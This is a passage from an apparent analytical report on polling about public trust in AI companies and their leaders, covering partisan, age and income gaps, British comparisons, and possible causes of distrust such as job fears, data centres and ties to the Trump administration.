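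The reputation scores changed in the same way. OpenAI's score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and 12 points higher in 2026. The gap also widened for Nvidia, Meta, X and TikTok. A company with 325 raters gets perhaps 150 from each party. If individual scores typically vary by about 20 points, chance could easily produce a party gap of four points but would be very unlikely to produce one of 12, so OpenAI's gap is almost certainly real. Anthropic's measured gap is one point, and the true gap could be zero or a few points in either direction.

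According to The Harris Poll, people in the 2010s saw technology companies as sympathetic to progressive causes, and the companies had better reputations among Democrats than among Republicans. That pattern has reversed since 2024 for companies that make chips, run social networks and sell chatbots, so OpenAI's actions alone cannot explain the change.

The most obvious explanation is the change of president. Joe Biden was in office when Pew asked in August 2024, and Donald Trump was in office when it asked again. People tend to trust a government more when their own party runs it, and the share of Democrats who lacked confidence in AI regulation rose by 20 points while the share of Republicans who did fell by nine. Trump has embraced the AI industry, so if voters have come to see AI companies as his allies, their views of the companies should move in the same direction as their views of his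 government. This happened in both parties. Among Republicans, the two changes were almost the same size. Among Democrats, views of the companies changed less than a third as much as views of regulation, perhaps because Democrats can dislike Trump's regulators without blaming the companies for them.

Axios also points to worries about work. In the Harris surveys, 40% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans expected AI to harm their careers and wages. That eight-point difference is too small to explain much of the gap between the parties by itself. If people who fear for their jobs were 30 points more likely than others to distrust AI companies, it would produce a gap of about 2.4 points, compared with the 12 points Pew found. Job fears may have become a more political subject among Democrats, but a single survey can't measure that change.

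Anthropic is the exception that best fits the partisan explanation. In 2026 it angered the Trump administration by refusing to relax its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. This open conflict makes it hard to mistake for a Trump ally, and its reputation hardly differs by party. The case is suggestive, but 2026 was Anthropic's first year in the poll, so there is no earlier score to compare (The Washington Times, 2026). The ranking therefore can't show whether the dispute lowered Anthropic's reputation among Republicans, raised it among Democrats or had no effect.

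Republican goodwill may already have peaked. Gallup found that the share of Republicans who trusted businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 41% to 35% in the year to 2026, the largest drop of any political group, though Republicans remained the most trusting. Gallup asked about businesses in general, so the result does not contradict the Harris scores. But it suggests that a president who is friendly to AI cannot keep his supporters favorable toward it indefinitely.

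### Age and income

Young adults account for a disproportionate share of the recent fall in trust. In 2025, 30% of Americans aged 18 to 29 trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, almost exactly the national average. A year later 20% did, and the share who answered "not at all" had risen from 29% to 41%. Because this group makes up about a fifth of American adults, its ten-point fall accounts for two points of the national decline, or half of it. Trust among older adults fell by about two and a half points on average.

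Young adults' opinion of AI worsened too. In 2024, 27% of adults under 30 believed that AI does more harm than good. By 2026, 47% did, compared with 39% of all adults. Young people were relatively relaxed about AI when chatbots were new, so age alone cannot explain their hostility. It developed after they had used the products for some time, and during years when many of them were looking for a first job.

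In the Harris surveys, worry about AI and jobs did not rise or fall steadily with age. Among Generation Z (people born from about 1997), 42% expected AI to harm job opportunities and wages for people like them. Millennials, the next older generation, were the least worried at 33%, and baby boomers were in between at 37%.

Income seems to divide Americans at least as much as party does. In the Morning Consult survey that Laughlin presented, net trust in AI companies was 33 points higher among people earning $100,000 or more than among those earning under $50,000. Net trust is the share who trust the companies minus the share who distrust them, so it falls two points when one person in a hundred switches from trust to distrust. The income gap is therefore equivalent to about 16 people in every hundred answering differently, compared with a party gap of 12 points in Pew's survey. The comparison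 is approximate because the questions were not identical.

The Harris Poll also reports that higher-income Americans see AI companies more favorably than lower-income Americans do. Part of the gap may reflect broader confidence in business among people who have benefited from it. The gap does not seem to arise because better-off people feel safer from AI itself. In Anthropic's survey, people with postgraduate degrees were almost ten points more likely to worry about job losses than people with a high school education or less. Well-paid graduates apparently expect AI to disrupt work, perhaps including their own, but many of them still trust the companies.

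### AI companies beside tobacco, utilities and social media

The best comparisons between distrust of AI companies and distrust of other industries are British. In January 2025, YouGov asked 5,697 adults in Great Britain how favourable or unfavourable they felt toward technology companies that create AI models. *How favourable or unfavourable do you feel about technology companies* (2025) gives six figures. If they follow YouGov's usual order of answers, 18% felt favourable, 40% unfavourable and 30% neither, while 11% were unsure, making net favourability about minus 22.

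YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* found that by autumn 2026 most Britons had negative opinions of AI firms, though tobacco and gambling firms were far more unpopular. Hale (2026), in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*, puts the share who viewed AI firms negatively at three in five.

YouGov (2026) had asked 2,051 British adults about several other industries that June. The table shows those results beside the January 2025 figures for AI.

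| Industry | Date | Favourable | Unfavourable | Very unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies that create AI models | January 2025 | 18% | 40% | 16% |
| Social media companies | June 2026 | 13% | 57% | 27% |
| Water, electricity and gas suppliers | June 2026 | 12% | 62% | 27% |
| Tobacco | June 2026 | 4% | 77% | 63% |

At about 60% unfavourable, AI companies would now rank with social media firms and with British water and energy suppliers, which are known for high bills and bad service. They would still be much less disliked than the tobacco industry, toward which nearly two-thirds of all British adults feel *very* unfavourable. In January 2025 only 16% felt that way about the makers of AI models, and even if that share has doubled since, it is about half of tobacco's.

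If the share of Britons with a negative opinion of AI companies rose from 40% to about 60% in 21 months, that would be one of the sharpest changes in any of these surveys. The size of the increase is unlikely to be exact, because the later survey compared AI firms with other industries, including gambling, which may have affected the answers, and a news report rounded its result to "three in five". But most Britons now have a negative opinion, so the increase was more than ten points whatever the exact figure.

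The shift did not require many admirers to change their minds, because in January 2025 41% of Britons were neutral or unsure, more than twice the share with a favourable opinion. If half of that group formed an unfavourable opinion of the companies, the unfavourable share would reach 60% even if every admirer kept their view. This is a common way for a new industry to become unpopular, as people who start without a view more often form a bad one than a good one.

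### Britain, America and elsewhere

Pollsters rarely ask people in several countries the same question about AI companies, so there is no reliable international ranking of trust in these companies. Surveys that cover many countries are mostly about the technology itself.

In February 2026, 59% of Americans had little or no confidence in companies, and about the same share of Britons had a negative opinion of AI firms that autumn. The American question was about responsible conduct and the British one about overall feeling, so the figures are only roughly comparable and the match is partly luck. Still, both results show that hostility toward AI companies is not peculiar to American politics. In another British survey, by King's College London, 65% of the public expected AI's economic benefits to go mainly to wealthy investors and large companies.

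Distrust in Britain also extends to companies that only use AI. In December 2025, YouGov asked Britons about their trust in different kinds of business to use AI, and trust did not exceed distrust in any sector. Gallup found similar distrust among Americans when it asked about businesses in general.

The direction of change is harder to compare. Opinion in Britain worsened sharply between January 2025 and autumn 2026, while Pew found no overall change in America between August 2024 and February 2026. The British shift may simply reflect people forming a first opinion. Timing could also matter, because Pew's latest survey is more than six months older than YouGov's. Gallup's May survey suggests that some American opinion had worsened by then, and Pew's next reading may be lower.

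Dreksler and colleagues concluded from earlier surveys that people in both countries were probably more concerned than optimistic about AI, but that many felt both ways. They also found that most people in North America and Europe did not expect AI to take their own jobs within the next few years. Opinion has since moved, at least in Britain, where 57% of the public now expect AI to cause widespread unemployment, according to King's College London. However, that figure concerns unemployment across the country, not whether people expect to lose their own jobs.

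### How use can rise while trust falls

The share of Americans who use ChatGPT rose from 18% in July 2023 to 44% by February 2026. Pew changed the question slightly in its last survey, but the increase is too large for that to matter much. Use and trust rose together until 2025. Over the following year, use grew by another ten points while trust in businesses' use of AI fell by four points.

People who use a technology a lot tend to think better of the companies behind it. In the British survey of social media companies, 67% of people who spent up to half an hour a day on social media had an unfavourable view of the companies, compared with 36% of those who spent more than four hours. The industry as a whole was still very unpopular. In the United States, Anthropic's heaviest users also trusted AI companies more than other people did.

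Even if using chatbots directly caused people to trust the companies, the effect on national opinion would be small. The next table shows why, using Pew's figures for the shares of users and levels of trust invented for the example.

| | Adults who use chatbots | Trust among users | Trust among non-users | Trust among all adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 33% | 45% | 27% | 33% |
| 2026, if every new user becomes as trusting as the old ones | 49% | 45% | 27% | 36% |
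| 2026, if trust also falls six points in both groups | 49% | 39% | 21% | 30% |

In this example, users are 18 points more trusting than non-users, and their number grows by half in under two years, but this raises national trust by only three points. A modest drop in trust among both groups, caused by something in the news, more than cancels that gain. The public as a whole then trusts the companies less, even though more people use AI and users still trust the companies more than non-users do.

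The assumption behind the middle row is also generous. People who already liked AI companies were probably quicker to try chatbots, so some of the difference between users and non-users existed before anyone signed up. Later users may try ChatGPT because their colleagues do, and keep their earlier doubts. Jack Stilgoe, a professor of science and technology policy at University College London, told King's College London that the researchers' findings did not match companies' common assumption that the people most familiar with a new technology will like it most. Many participants saw the uses of AI and also worried about its dangers.

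Young Americans are a good test of the link between using AI and trusting the companies, because they were early users. Among adults under 30, trust in businesses' use of AI fell by a third between 2025 and 2026. They are still the age group most likely to use ChatGPT, but the only one whose use did not grow in the year to February 2026. Nearly everyone in the group who wanted a chatbot may already have had one, or distrust may have begun to put some of them off. They do not appear to have stopped using ChatGPT in large numbers.

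People can find a product useful without trusting the company that makes it. In Pew's survey, 61% of chatbot users said that chatbots helped their productivity and 9% said that they hurt it. Users can test this for themselves every day, but they have to predict whether OpenAI or Google will act responsibly, and most of that conduct will be out of sight. A chatbot's ability to write a good email is not much evidence about it. Similarly, only 12% of British households think well of their utility companies, but they keep using the services.

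People have little choice about some of their AI use. In Pew's survey, 60% of Americans said they read the AI summaries at the top of search results, more than the 49% who use chatbots. Search engines show these summaries whether or not users ask for them. Among employed adults, 38% use chatbots for work tasks, and some of them presumably do so because a manager expects it. An accountant who uses Copilot because her firm adopted it counts as a user in the statistics, even if she dislikes Microsoft.

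Distrust keeps some people from using chatbots. Of the Americans who don't use them, 54% gave concern about their personal information as a major reason, and 45% said they did not trust the answers to be accurate. The most common major reason, at 60%, was lack of interest. Since non-users are about half the population, a little over a quarter of all American adults avoid chatbots largely or partly because of privacy. Only 5% of non-users thought it extremely or very likely that they would use a chatbot in the next twelve months, and another 16% thought it somewhat likely.

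## What people think of AI company leaders

Most Americans do not expect technology leaders to act in the public interest, and most young adults distrust every AI leader CNBC asked about. Some of those leaders are widely disliked, while others are mostly unknown.

### Technology leaders beside other groups

Pew surveyed 3,525 US adults in November 2026, and 1,754 of them rated their confidence in technology company leaders to act in the public's best interests. According to *One in three Americans has confidence in tech company leaders, Pew finds* (2026), from the New York news site FingerLakes1, 4% had a great deal of confidence, 29% a fair amount, 45% little and 22% none. The margin of error was 2.6 points.

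Pew has asked the same question about other groups since 2016. The table compares the November results with the October 2025 results in Pew Research Center's *Trust in Science Survey* (2026). Each figure combines responses of "a great deal" and "a fair amount" of confidence.

| Group | October 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The military | 76% | 75% |
| Police officers | 70% | 71% |
| Religious leaders | 56% | 56% |
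| Journalists | 47% | 52% |
| Business leaders | 36% | 38% |
| Technology company leaders | not asked | 33% |
| Elected officials | 28% | 32% |

Ludwig describes confidence in technology leaders as lower than in the other groups, but elected officials scored one point less, so the two are about level. Timing may have raised officials' score, because Pew held its interviews about two weeks after the midterm elections. In 2018, confidence in elected officials rose from 25% early in the year to 37% just after the midterms.

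Business leaders are the closest comparison. Pew asked the other half of the sample about them, and 38% expressed confidence, five points more than for technology leaders. With about 1,750 people in each half, chance alone would seldom produce a gap that large, so Americans probably trust technology leaders a little less than executives in general. But the highest confidence in business leaders in any of these surveys was 48%, in April 2020. Most of the distrust of technology leaders would apply to almost any group of chief executives. It doesn't seem to come from suspicion of technical experts, since 77% of Americans had confidence in scientists in October 2025.

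Technology leaders already ranked low four years before ChatGPT came out. Pew Research Center's *Why Americans Don't Fully Trust Many Who Hold Positions of Power* (2019) surveyed more than 10,000 people in late 2018 about eight groups with power and responsibility, and found the least confidence in members of Congress and technology leaders. Next TV's *Pew* reports that 77% thought technology leaders acted unethically at least some of the time, compared with 81% for members of Congress. Because "some of the time" is a low bar, the ranking is more informative than the 77%, which also can't be compared with the 33% from 2026.

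### Nine executives and two possible answers

In a poll, CNBC and Generation Lab asked young adults "who do you trust to act responsibly on AI?" (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately*). The table combines Wilkins's figures with those from TechSpot and TechRadar's *Young people increasingly don't trust AI*.

| Leader | Company | Trust | Don't trust |
|---|---|---|---|
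| Satya Nadella | Microsoft | 35% | 65% |
| Sam Altman | OpenAI | 31% | 69% |
| Elon Musk | xAI, SpaceX | 30% | 70% |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Meta | 29% | 71% |
| Jensen Huang | Nvidia | 26–29% | about 70% |
| Sundar Pichai | Google | 26% | about 75% |
| Dario Amodei | Anthropic | 24% | about 75% |
| Peter Thiel | Palantir | 21% | 79% |
| Alex Karp | Palantir | 19% | 81% |

Huang's trust score is a range because TechSpot gives only his place in the order, between Zuckerberg and Pichai. For the six leaders with exact figures for both trust and distrust, the two add up to 100%, so these results contain no undecided respondents. Amodei's 24% trust therefore implies about 76% distrust. TechRadar reports 75%, and Lahiri (2026), in *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?*, reports around 75%. The accounts differ more on Altman, the second most trusted of the nine leaders. Gizmodo's *Tech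 CEOs Overwhelmingly Distrusted by Young* puts distrust of him at about 75%, while Wilkins puts it at 69%, which fits much better with the 31% who trusted him.

If the poll was about as accurate as a random sample of its size, its margin of error was roughly three points. The gaps between Altman, Musk and Zuckerberg are then too small to rank them, but the seven-point gap between Altman and Amodei is probably more than chance. Palantir's leaders received the two lowest trust scores. TechSpot mentions the company's work for immigration authorities and the Pentagon, which is a reasonable guess at the cause, though the scores alone can't confirm it.

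Musk and Zuckerberg, the two most famous men on the list, were already unpopular with young adults. Sakla reports that in Pew's survey of early 2025, 67% of adults under 30 had an unfavourable view of Musk and 70% had one of Zuckerberg. Eighteen months later, 70% of CNBC's slightly older group distrusted Musk on AI and 71% distrusted Zuckerberg. Young people probably answered CNBC based on their general opinion of the two men, and the figures show no clear sign that this opinion had worsened.

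Altman is a different case. Tech Oversight's *National Tracking Poll* (2026) asked 1,800 registered voters for their overall opinion of him and of Zuckerberg in December 2025, and accepted "don't know" or "no opinion" as an answer:

| | Favourable | Unfavourable | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark Zuckerberg | 33% | 49% | 18% |
| Sam Altman | 26% | 30% | 44% |

The two men's unfavourable shares are 19 points apart, but distrust of them differed by only two points in CNBC's poll. Age and question wording may explain some of this discrepancy, but the main reason is probably the forced choice, which also raised distrust of Huang.

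A forced choice can change the order in which leaders rank. In CNBC's poll, 24% of respondents said they trusted Amodei and 30% said they trusted Musk. Suppose half of the respondents had never heard of Amodei, as Verasight found among all adults. If none of that half said they trusted him, 48% of the people who had heard of him did. If one in ten of that half said they trusted him, the figure among people who had heard of him was 38%. It would fall below Musk's 30% only if more than about 18% of the people who had never heard of Amodei said they trusted him. Amodei may therefore rank below Musk more because many people don't know who he is than because of anything he has done.

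Pollsters can avoid unfamiliar names by asking about leaders as a group. In November 2026, for example, YouGov asked how trustworthy the leaders of major AI companies are. But each respondent then decides whom to picture, so someone who can name only Musk is rating Musk rather than the group.

Some of the coverage claimed more than CNBC's data supported. Respondents could choose only "trust" or "don't trust", so the poll did not measure how strongly they felt and cannot support Wilkins's headline that young people passionately hate the executives. Pew did measure strength of feeling for two of them, and found that 36% of adults had a *very* unfavourable view of Musk and 26% of Zuckerberg. A single poll of these nine leaders also cannot support TechRadar's description of distrust among the young as growing.

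TechRadar also pointed to the 45% of respondents who expected AI to harm their careers as a reason for the distrust, but this can't be the whole explanation. Even if all of them distrusted Karp, at least another 36% of the sample distrusted him without expecting AI to harm their careers. For Nadella, the most trusted of the nine leaders, the equivalent figure is 20%.

### Trust in the products and in the people behind them

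Americans are more likely to say that AI companies make useful products than that their leaders are credible. Laughlin reports how many of 1,048 adults agreed with each of 16 positive statements about US AI companies in a May 2026 Morning Consult survey. About three in ten agreed that the companies were making information easier to access (31%) and that they were advancing medical and scientific research (30%), and 24% agreed that they were innovative and their technology impressive. Only 12% agreed that the companies' leaders were generally credible and trustworthy, the lowest share for any statement.

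On a separate list of negative statements, 28% agreed that people who are not trustworthy run the companies, more than twice the 12% who said the leaders are honest. At least 60% of the public therefore agreed with neither statement.

The next table compares trust in each company's AI brand with trust in its leader. Morning Consult surveyed adults of all ages about the brands in March and April 2026, and CNBC surveyed young adults about the leaders that August. The table leaves out distrust because CNBC's poll had no "no opinion" answer, which distorts its distrust figures much more than its trust figures.

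| Brand | Trust the brand | Leader | Trust the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Copilot | 37% | Nadella | 35% |
| OpenAI | 32% | Altman | 31% |
| Meta AI | 38% | Zuckerberg | 29% |
| Gemini | 38% | Pichai | 26% |
| Anthropic | 17% | Amodei | 24% |
| xAI | about 9% | Musk | 30% |

In one poll, 69% of respondents distrusted Altman, while 23% distrusted OpenAI in a Morning Consult poll. Only Morning Consult accepted "no opinion" as an answer, which may explain the gap. Almost the same share trusted Altman as trusted OpenAI, so the two polls are compatible with the public thinking about as well of Altman as of his company.

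The ratings of Musk and Zuckerberg do seem to differ from those of their companies' AI. Musk is far better known than xAI, so he has both more admirers and more critics. Zuckerberg trails Meta AI by nine points, and unfamiliarity can't be the reason, since nearly everyone knows him. People can try Meta AI in an app they already use, but they judge Zuckerberg largely on two decades of news about Facebook. Pichai's larger deficit may simply be because Gemini benefits from Google's name and he may not.

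The age of CNBC's respondents explains some of these gaps. Among Generation Z, average trust in the main AI brands exceeded distrust by 4 points, compared with 12 points for all adults. Laughlin notes that this generation is less trusting of consumer brands in general. But among Americans aged 18 to 29, trust in ChatGPT, the best-known product, still exceeded distrust by about 13 points.

Anthropic ranked 15th for reputation in the 2026 Harris survey, while its chief executive, Amodei, came seventh of nine in CNBC's poll. Harris asked adults of all ages who already knew Anthropic about its general reputation. CNBC asked young adults only about responsible conduct, whether or not they knew of Amodei. Because of these differences, the rankings do not establish that people admire the company and dislike its chief executive.

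Small AI firms tend to score better when only people who know them rate them. *Few People Trust AI*, by Caliber, which sells reputation tracking, found that few people knew Anthropic, Cohere, Perplexity or Mistral, but those who did rated them highly. Cohere scored highest of any company, at 81 out of 100, and Meta lowest, at 61. Anthropic's high rank is therefore partly typical of firms known only to enthusiasts and professionals. In the one comparison that includes people who know neither Amodei nor Anthropic, more people trusted him than trusted the company. To settle whether he helps or hurts Anthropic, a poll would have to ask the same people about both and let them answer "don't know".

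### Musk, Zuckerberg and politics

Opinions of Musk are more divided by party than opinions of any AI company. Pew surveyed 5,086 adults for Sakla's study in late January and early February 2025, when Musk was leading the Trump administration's effort to cut federal spending. It found that 73% of Republicans and Republican leaners viewed him favourably, compared with 12% of Democrats and Democratic leaners.

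| Unfavourable view of | Republicans | Democrats | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | 24% | 85% | 61 points |
| Mark Zuckerberg | 60% | 76% | 16 points |

In 2026, Republicans and Democrats differed by 12 points on Pew's question about whether companies would use AI responsibly, about a fifth of the party gap in Musk's ratings. His record on AI is unlikely to explain such a sharp split over him, since few Americans had heard of xAI. Sakla connects the split to Musk's work for Trump, which is very likely right. But a single survey isn't enough to tell how much his rating changed when he entered politics, because some Democrats may have disliked him already.

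Republicans' support for Musk was weaker among the young. Among Republicans under 30, 47% had an unfavourable view of him, compared with 16% of those aged 50 and over, while Democrats of all ages disliked him about equally. The age gap among Republicans was an early hint of the pattern in CNBC's poll, in which only 30% of young adults trusted him.

Musk has also warned for years that AI could be catastrophic. In the spoken interviews that Slingshot Strategies recorded in May 2026, his warnings resonated with many respondents, but a majority did not trust him to manage the risk.

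Trump has also appeared with technology leaders other than Musk, including Zuckerberg and Altman, whom he hosted at a White House dinner in September 2025. When Tech Oversight described the dinner to voters, 42% said such events let companies exert undue influence on policymakers, 35% said they let policymakers hear the industry's concerns, and 22% were not sure. Tech Oversight chose the question, but the answers were fairly evenly split.

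Zuckerberg is unpopular in both parties. Only 2% of Pew's respondents viewed him very favourably, compared with 11% for Musk. When Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word manifesto in August 2026 promising "personal superintelligence for everyone", the technology journalist Russell Brandom argued that his reputation would undermine the message. In his essay, which Common Dreams quotes, Brandom attributes the public's resistance to AI partly to their experience of social media, and cites a survey in which 64% of Americans thought social media had harmed democracy.

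The polls support Brandom's claim that Zuckerberg is unpopular, and Brandom's explanation fits the fact that people in both parties dislike him. It is less clear from the polls whether this dislike extends to Meta's AI. As many adults trusted Meta AI as trusted Gemini, but twice as many distrusted it (30%, compared with 15% for Gemini). Zuckerberg's history may have led more people to distrust Meta's chatbot without reducing the number who trust it.

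### Altman and Amodei

Altman's critics often bring up his dismissal in November 2023 by OpenAI's board, which said he had not been consistently candid with it. He returned within a week, after most of the staff threatened to leave. In 2026 the *New Yorker* published an investigation of his leadership. The dismissal and the investigation are obvious possible reasons why people distrust him, and both matter a good deal to those who follow the industry.

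The public had paid less attention. Two years after the dismissal, 44% of registered voters still had no opinion of Altman. The dismissal and the investigation may have damaged his standing among young adults, but he did no worse with them in August than Musk or Zuckerberg. The two episodes may also explain some of the strong dislike among people who know him well, but showing that would require asking the same question before and after, or asking critics what they had heard.

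Tech Oversight's December poll also casts doubt on the worst figure for Altman, a net favourability of minus 36 in the group's June poll. The December figure was minus 4, and Verasight's was minus 10. A real improvement of 32 points in half a year would be very unusual for someone so many people have no view of, so the June poll's sample or design probably made him look more unpopular than he was. The December poll was carried out by Morning Consult and its result was less useful to the campaign group, which is a reason to give it more weight.

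Huang's standing may have changed since the CNBC and Verasight polls, which both predate his return to Nvidia. According to YouGov's *On Monday, the board of Nvidia announced it had re-hired Jensen Huang* (2026), the board brought him back in November 2026, two weeks after he resigned.

Slingshot Strategies asked interviewees how a forecast of high unemployment, similar to Amodei's, made them feel about AI, and 48% expressed fear or firm opposition to AI replacing jobs. Their answers don't show whether they thought better of the forecaster for being frank or worse of him for building the technology anyway.

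In an August 2026 social media post quoted by Common Dreams, Amodei called the AI industry's unpopularity "fundamentally a crisis of trust". He said that people suspect companies, governments and the technology industry of finding new ways to "screw them over". He thought the causes went back decades and that AI was only the latest instance. He doubted that publicity could help, and named "actually curing cancer" as one of the few things that might.

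Amodei has an interest in spreading the blame so widely, but Pew's surveys partly support his explanation. Americans already ranked technology leaders beside members of Congress in 2018, and they have little confidence in business leaders of any kind. But "decades" is too long a timeline for the technology industry. As recently as 2015, 71% of Americans thought technology companies were good for the country, so the industry lost most of that goodwill during its current leaders' careers.

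## Why people distrust AI companies

Amodei blamed the AI industry's unpopularity on decades of accumulated distrust. Others blame job losses, data centres, harm to children, the use of creative work without permission, the wealth of the companies' owners or their closeness to Trump. The evidence best supports something like Amodei's explanation, at least for why distrust is so common. The industry's closeness to Trump helps explain which Americans distrust it. The evidence for the other causes is weaker, mainly because pollsters have asked what worries people about AI without testing whether those worries make them trust the companies less.

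A common worry may not be a cause of distrust. If people who fear for their jobs trust OpenAI as much as people who don't, job fears aren't the reason for distrust, however many people mention them. The best test is an experiment that raises the worry in a random half of a sample and then measures trust in both halves. The next best is a regression, which compares people who differ in the worry but are otherwise alike. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) used regressions and found that trust in AI companies is distinct from trust in government and trust in the technology. People who trusted the companies less were more in favor of slowing AI down. But the paper examined what trust predicts, so it doesn't show where the distrust came from. For most of the proposed causes, the only available checks are whether distrust rose after the cause appeared and whether the people most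 affected are the most distrustful.

### Distrust that was already there

In May 2023, 79% of Americans already distrusted businesses' use of AI, slightly more than in 2026. The big fights over data centres, the best-known lawsuits over chatbots and Trump's second term all came later, so they can't have created this distrust, though they may have kept it high.

People who felt that Facebook had misused their data could reasonably expect the next technology company to do the same. An opinion article in The Blaze, a conservative outlet, traces suspicion of AI companies to years of fights over social media censorship. In Taiwan, people with little trust in government and business also had little trust in AI, according to research cited in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of studies from many countries.

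Distrust of social media can't fully explain distrust of AI companies, though. In the 2024 Axios Harris ratings, Meta, X and TikTok's owner ByteDance had lower trust scores than OpenAI, Microsoft and Nvidia. John Gerzema, who runs the Harris Poll, explained in TND's *Americans grow wary of AI in social media, express deepening distrust* that people thought the social media firms were building AI on platforms the public already distrusted. If distrust of social media had spread to the whole industry, OpenAI should have scored about as low as Meta.

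In 2023, Americans were also much more critical of businesses' use of AI than of technology companies in general, which 53% still considered good for the country in January 2024. The older distrust is therefore probably broader than anger at Facebook, and closer to a doubt that any large company behaves well when nobody is checking. *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (Blue Rose Research, 2026) found that 64% of Americans agreed that the country is rigged for the elite. A climate campaign group commissioned the research, but the result is consistent with the low confidence in business leaders that Pew has recorded for years.

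### Closeness to the Trump administration

Trump's opponents may dislike whatever he promotes, and people of any party may suspect that the companies are courting him to avoid regulation. In September 2026, he met technology leaders at the White House and said they had signed a "constitution" to police themselves (ABC News, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 2026). Krugman, in *One More Reason Americans Hate AI* (2026), cites a Wall Street Journal poll from the same month in which 7% of Americans trusted Trump's leadership on regulating AI, and argues that his support probably damages the technology's reputation further.

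Krugman's argument fits Democrats, whose distrust of AI companies rose between 2024 and 2026, while Republicans' distrust fell by about the same amount. The parties' views can diverge quickly. The Algorithmic Bridge's *How America Turned Against AI According to the Poll Data* reports that in October 2025, 56% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans polled in Wisconsin thought the costs of large data centres outweighed the benefits. Four months later, the figures were 85% and 55%.

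But independents in Wisconsin also moved, from 55% to 76%, which party loyalty can't easily explain. Nationally, the gains among Republicans cancelled out the losses among Democrats, so Trump's embrace of the industry seems to have changed who distrusts the companies much more than how many people do. Opinion of AI firms also worsened in Britain, where loyalty to a US party is unlikely to be the reason.

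Trump's name does not put Democrats off every proposal linked to him. The Rainey Center, an American policy group, told voters that Trump had announced a "Ratepayer Protection Pledge", under which technology companies would generate their own electricity for data centres. 46% of Democrats and 65% of Republicans supported the pledge. The survey did not test a version that left Trump out, so it is unclear how much his name reduced support.

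### The belief that the rich will gain

People who expect AI companies' owners to keep the profits have a reason to doubt the companies' promises that everyone else will benefit. In the King's College London survey, only 7% of the British public thought society would share AI's benefits fairly. Third Way, a centrist American think tank, interviewed people about data centres and found that they expected somebody else to benefit. One participant said, "We end up paying for their corporate welfare."

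People have visible reasons for the belief. Axios' *How the AI backlash could cost investors* notes that 600 OpenAI employees had recently sold $6.6 billion of stock, and that the head of the bank Standard Chartered had to apologise for saying AI would replace "lower-value human capital".

The belief that AI will increase economic inequality matches the political pattern of distrust better than job fears do. In the ABC poll, 66% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans saw a high risk of greater inequality, and Democrats also distrust AI companies more. Majorities of both parties saw a high risk to jobs. However, Democrats worry more about inequality in general, so the belief and the distrust may both come from their politics.

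The belief that AI will increase inequality does little to explain why trust differs by income. Similar majorities at every income level saw a high risk of greater inequality, yet Americans on lower incomes are far less trusting of AI companies than those on higher incomes. Most British employers (58%) also expect the gains to go mainly to wealthy investors and large companies, but they are much more optimistic about AI than the public. Whether the belief leads to distrust may depend on whether people expect to benefit themselves.

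### Fear for jobs

Job loss is among the most common worries about AI. In February 2026, YouGov found that 63% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. A month later, Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) put the share at seven in ten, with Generation Z the most pessimistic. These polls didn't measure distrust of AI companies, but people who expect AI to cut jobs could easily come to distrust the companies that earn money by selling software to do work people now do for wages.

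The best evidence that worry about jobs causes distrust comes from young adults. They are the most pessimistic about jobs in Quinnipiac's poll, and their trust in businesses' use of AI fell much more than other people's between 2025 and 2026. But other groups don't show the same link between worry and distrust. In Britain, 45% of graduate workers and 34% of non-graduate workers worry about AI replacing their own job, yet in America the better-off, who are more often graduates, trust the companies most. Most workers in the British survey (55%) weren't worried about their own job at all.

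In the one relevant experiment, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang gave people forecasts that AI would transform the economy at dates ranging from 2026 to 2060. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that the earlier dates made respondents slightly more anxious about losing their jobs, but did not meaningfully change when they thought job losses would come or whether they wanted the government to respond. Menon and Zhang did not measure trust in companies, but a forecast that hardly makes people more anxious seems unlikely to affect their trust much through fear alone.

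### Data centres and electricity bills

Data centres, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI models, use a lot of electricity and water. They also bring AI companies into towns where people previously knew those companies only through their apps. Opposition has grown quickly. In June and July 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 61% of Americans opposed a data centre in their area, up 12 points in four months. A Heatmap Pro survey, reported in Thubron's *71% of Americans now oppose data centers near their homes*, found 71% opposed, up from 42% nine months earlier.

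When the climate campaign America Is All In (2026) asked Americans for their top three concerns about a local data centre, 38% included higher utility costs, more than chose anything else. According to Harvard's Salata Institute, researchers at Harvard and MIT asked 1,000 Americans in November 2025 how a large facility would affect local electricity prices, pollution, jobs, growth and quality of life. They also asked whether people would support a data centre, a car factory, a warehouse or a petrochemical plant nearby, so they could see which expectations were associated with support.

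*Electricity rates aren't top concern about data centers, poll shows* (Axios, 2026) reports that about two-thirds of respondents expected a data centre to raise electricity prices, but that expectations about quality of life counted twice as much in explaining support. 40% supported a data centre in their area and 32% opposed it, compared with 23% and 52% for a petrochemical plant. Some people therefore supported a data centre even though they expected higher bills. The poll came before most of the rise in opposition, and bills may matter more now.

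A report cited by E&E News found that data centres had not yet raised electricity prices nationally, but were linked to higher prices on the PJM grid, which serves parts of the Midwest and Mid-Atlantic. Voters seem partly aware of this. In a poll for the campaign group Climate Power (2026), they blamed rising energy bills mostly on the cost of oil and gas and the war with Iran.

Annenberg's survey is the best evidence that data centres have not been a main cause of hostility to AI as a whole. While local opposition to data centres rose 12 points, the share of Americans who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country stayed at 39%. If half of the new opponents had also turned against AI, that share would have risen by about six points. Trust in the companies could still have fallen while opinion of AI stayed the same.

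Distrust probably also causes some of the opposition to data centres, since many people would apparently accept one on terms that they don't trust the company to keep. In the Rainey Center's poll, 56% of voters liked the promise that companies would generate their own electricity, but only 15% thought a voluntary pledge was enough and 61% wanted Congress to make it law. Navigator Research, a Democratic-leaning polling project, found a net score of plus 44 for building more data centres while making technology companies pay their fair share, and only plus 4 for slowing or stopping construction.

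### Creative work and children

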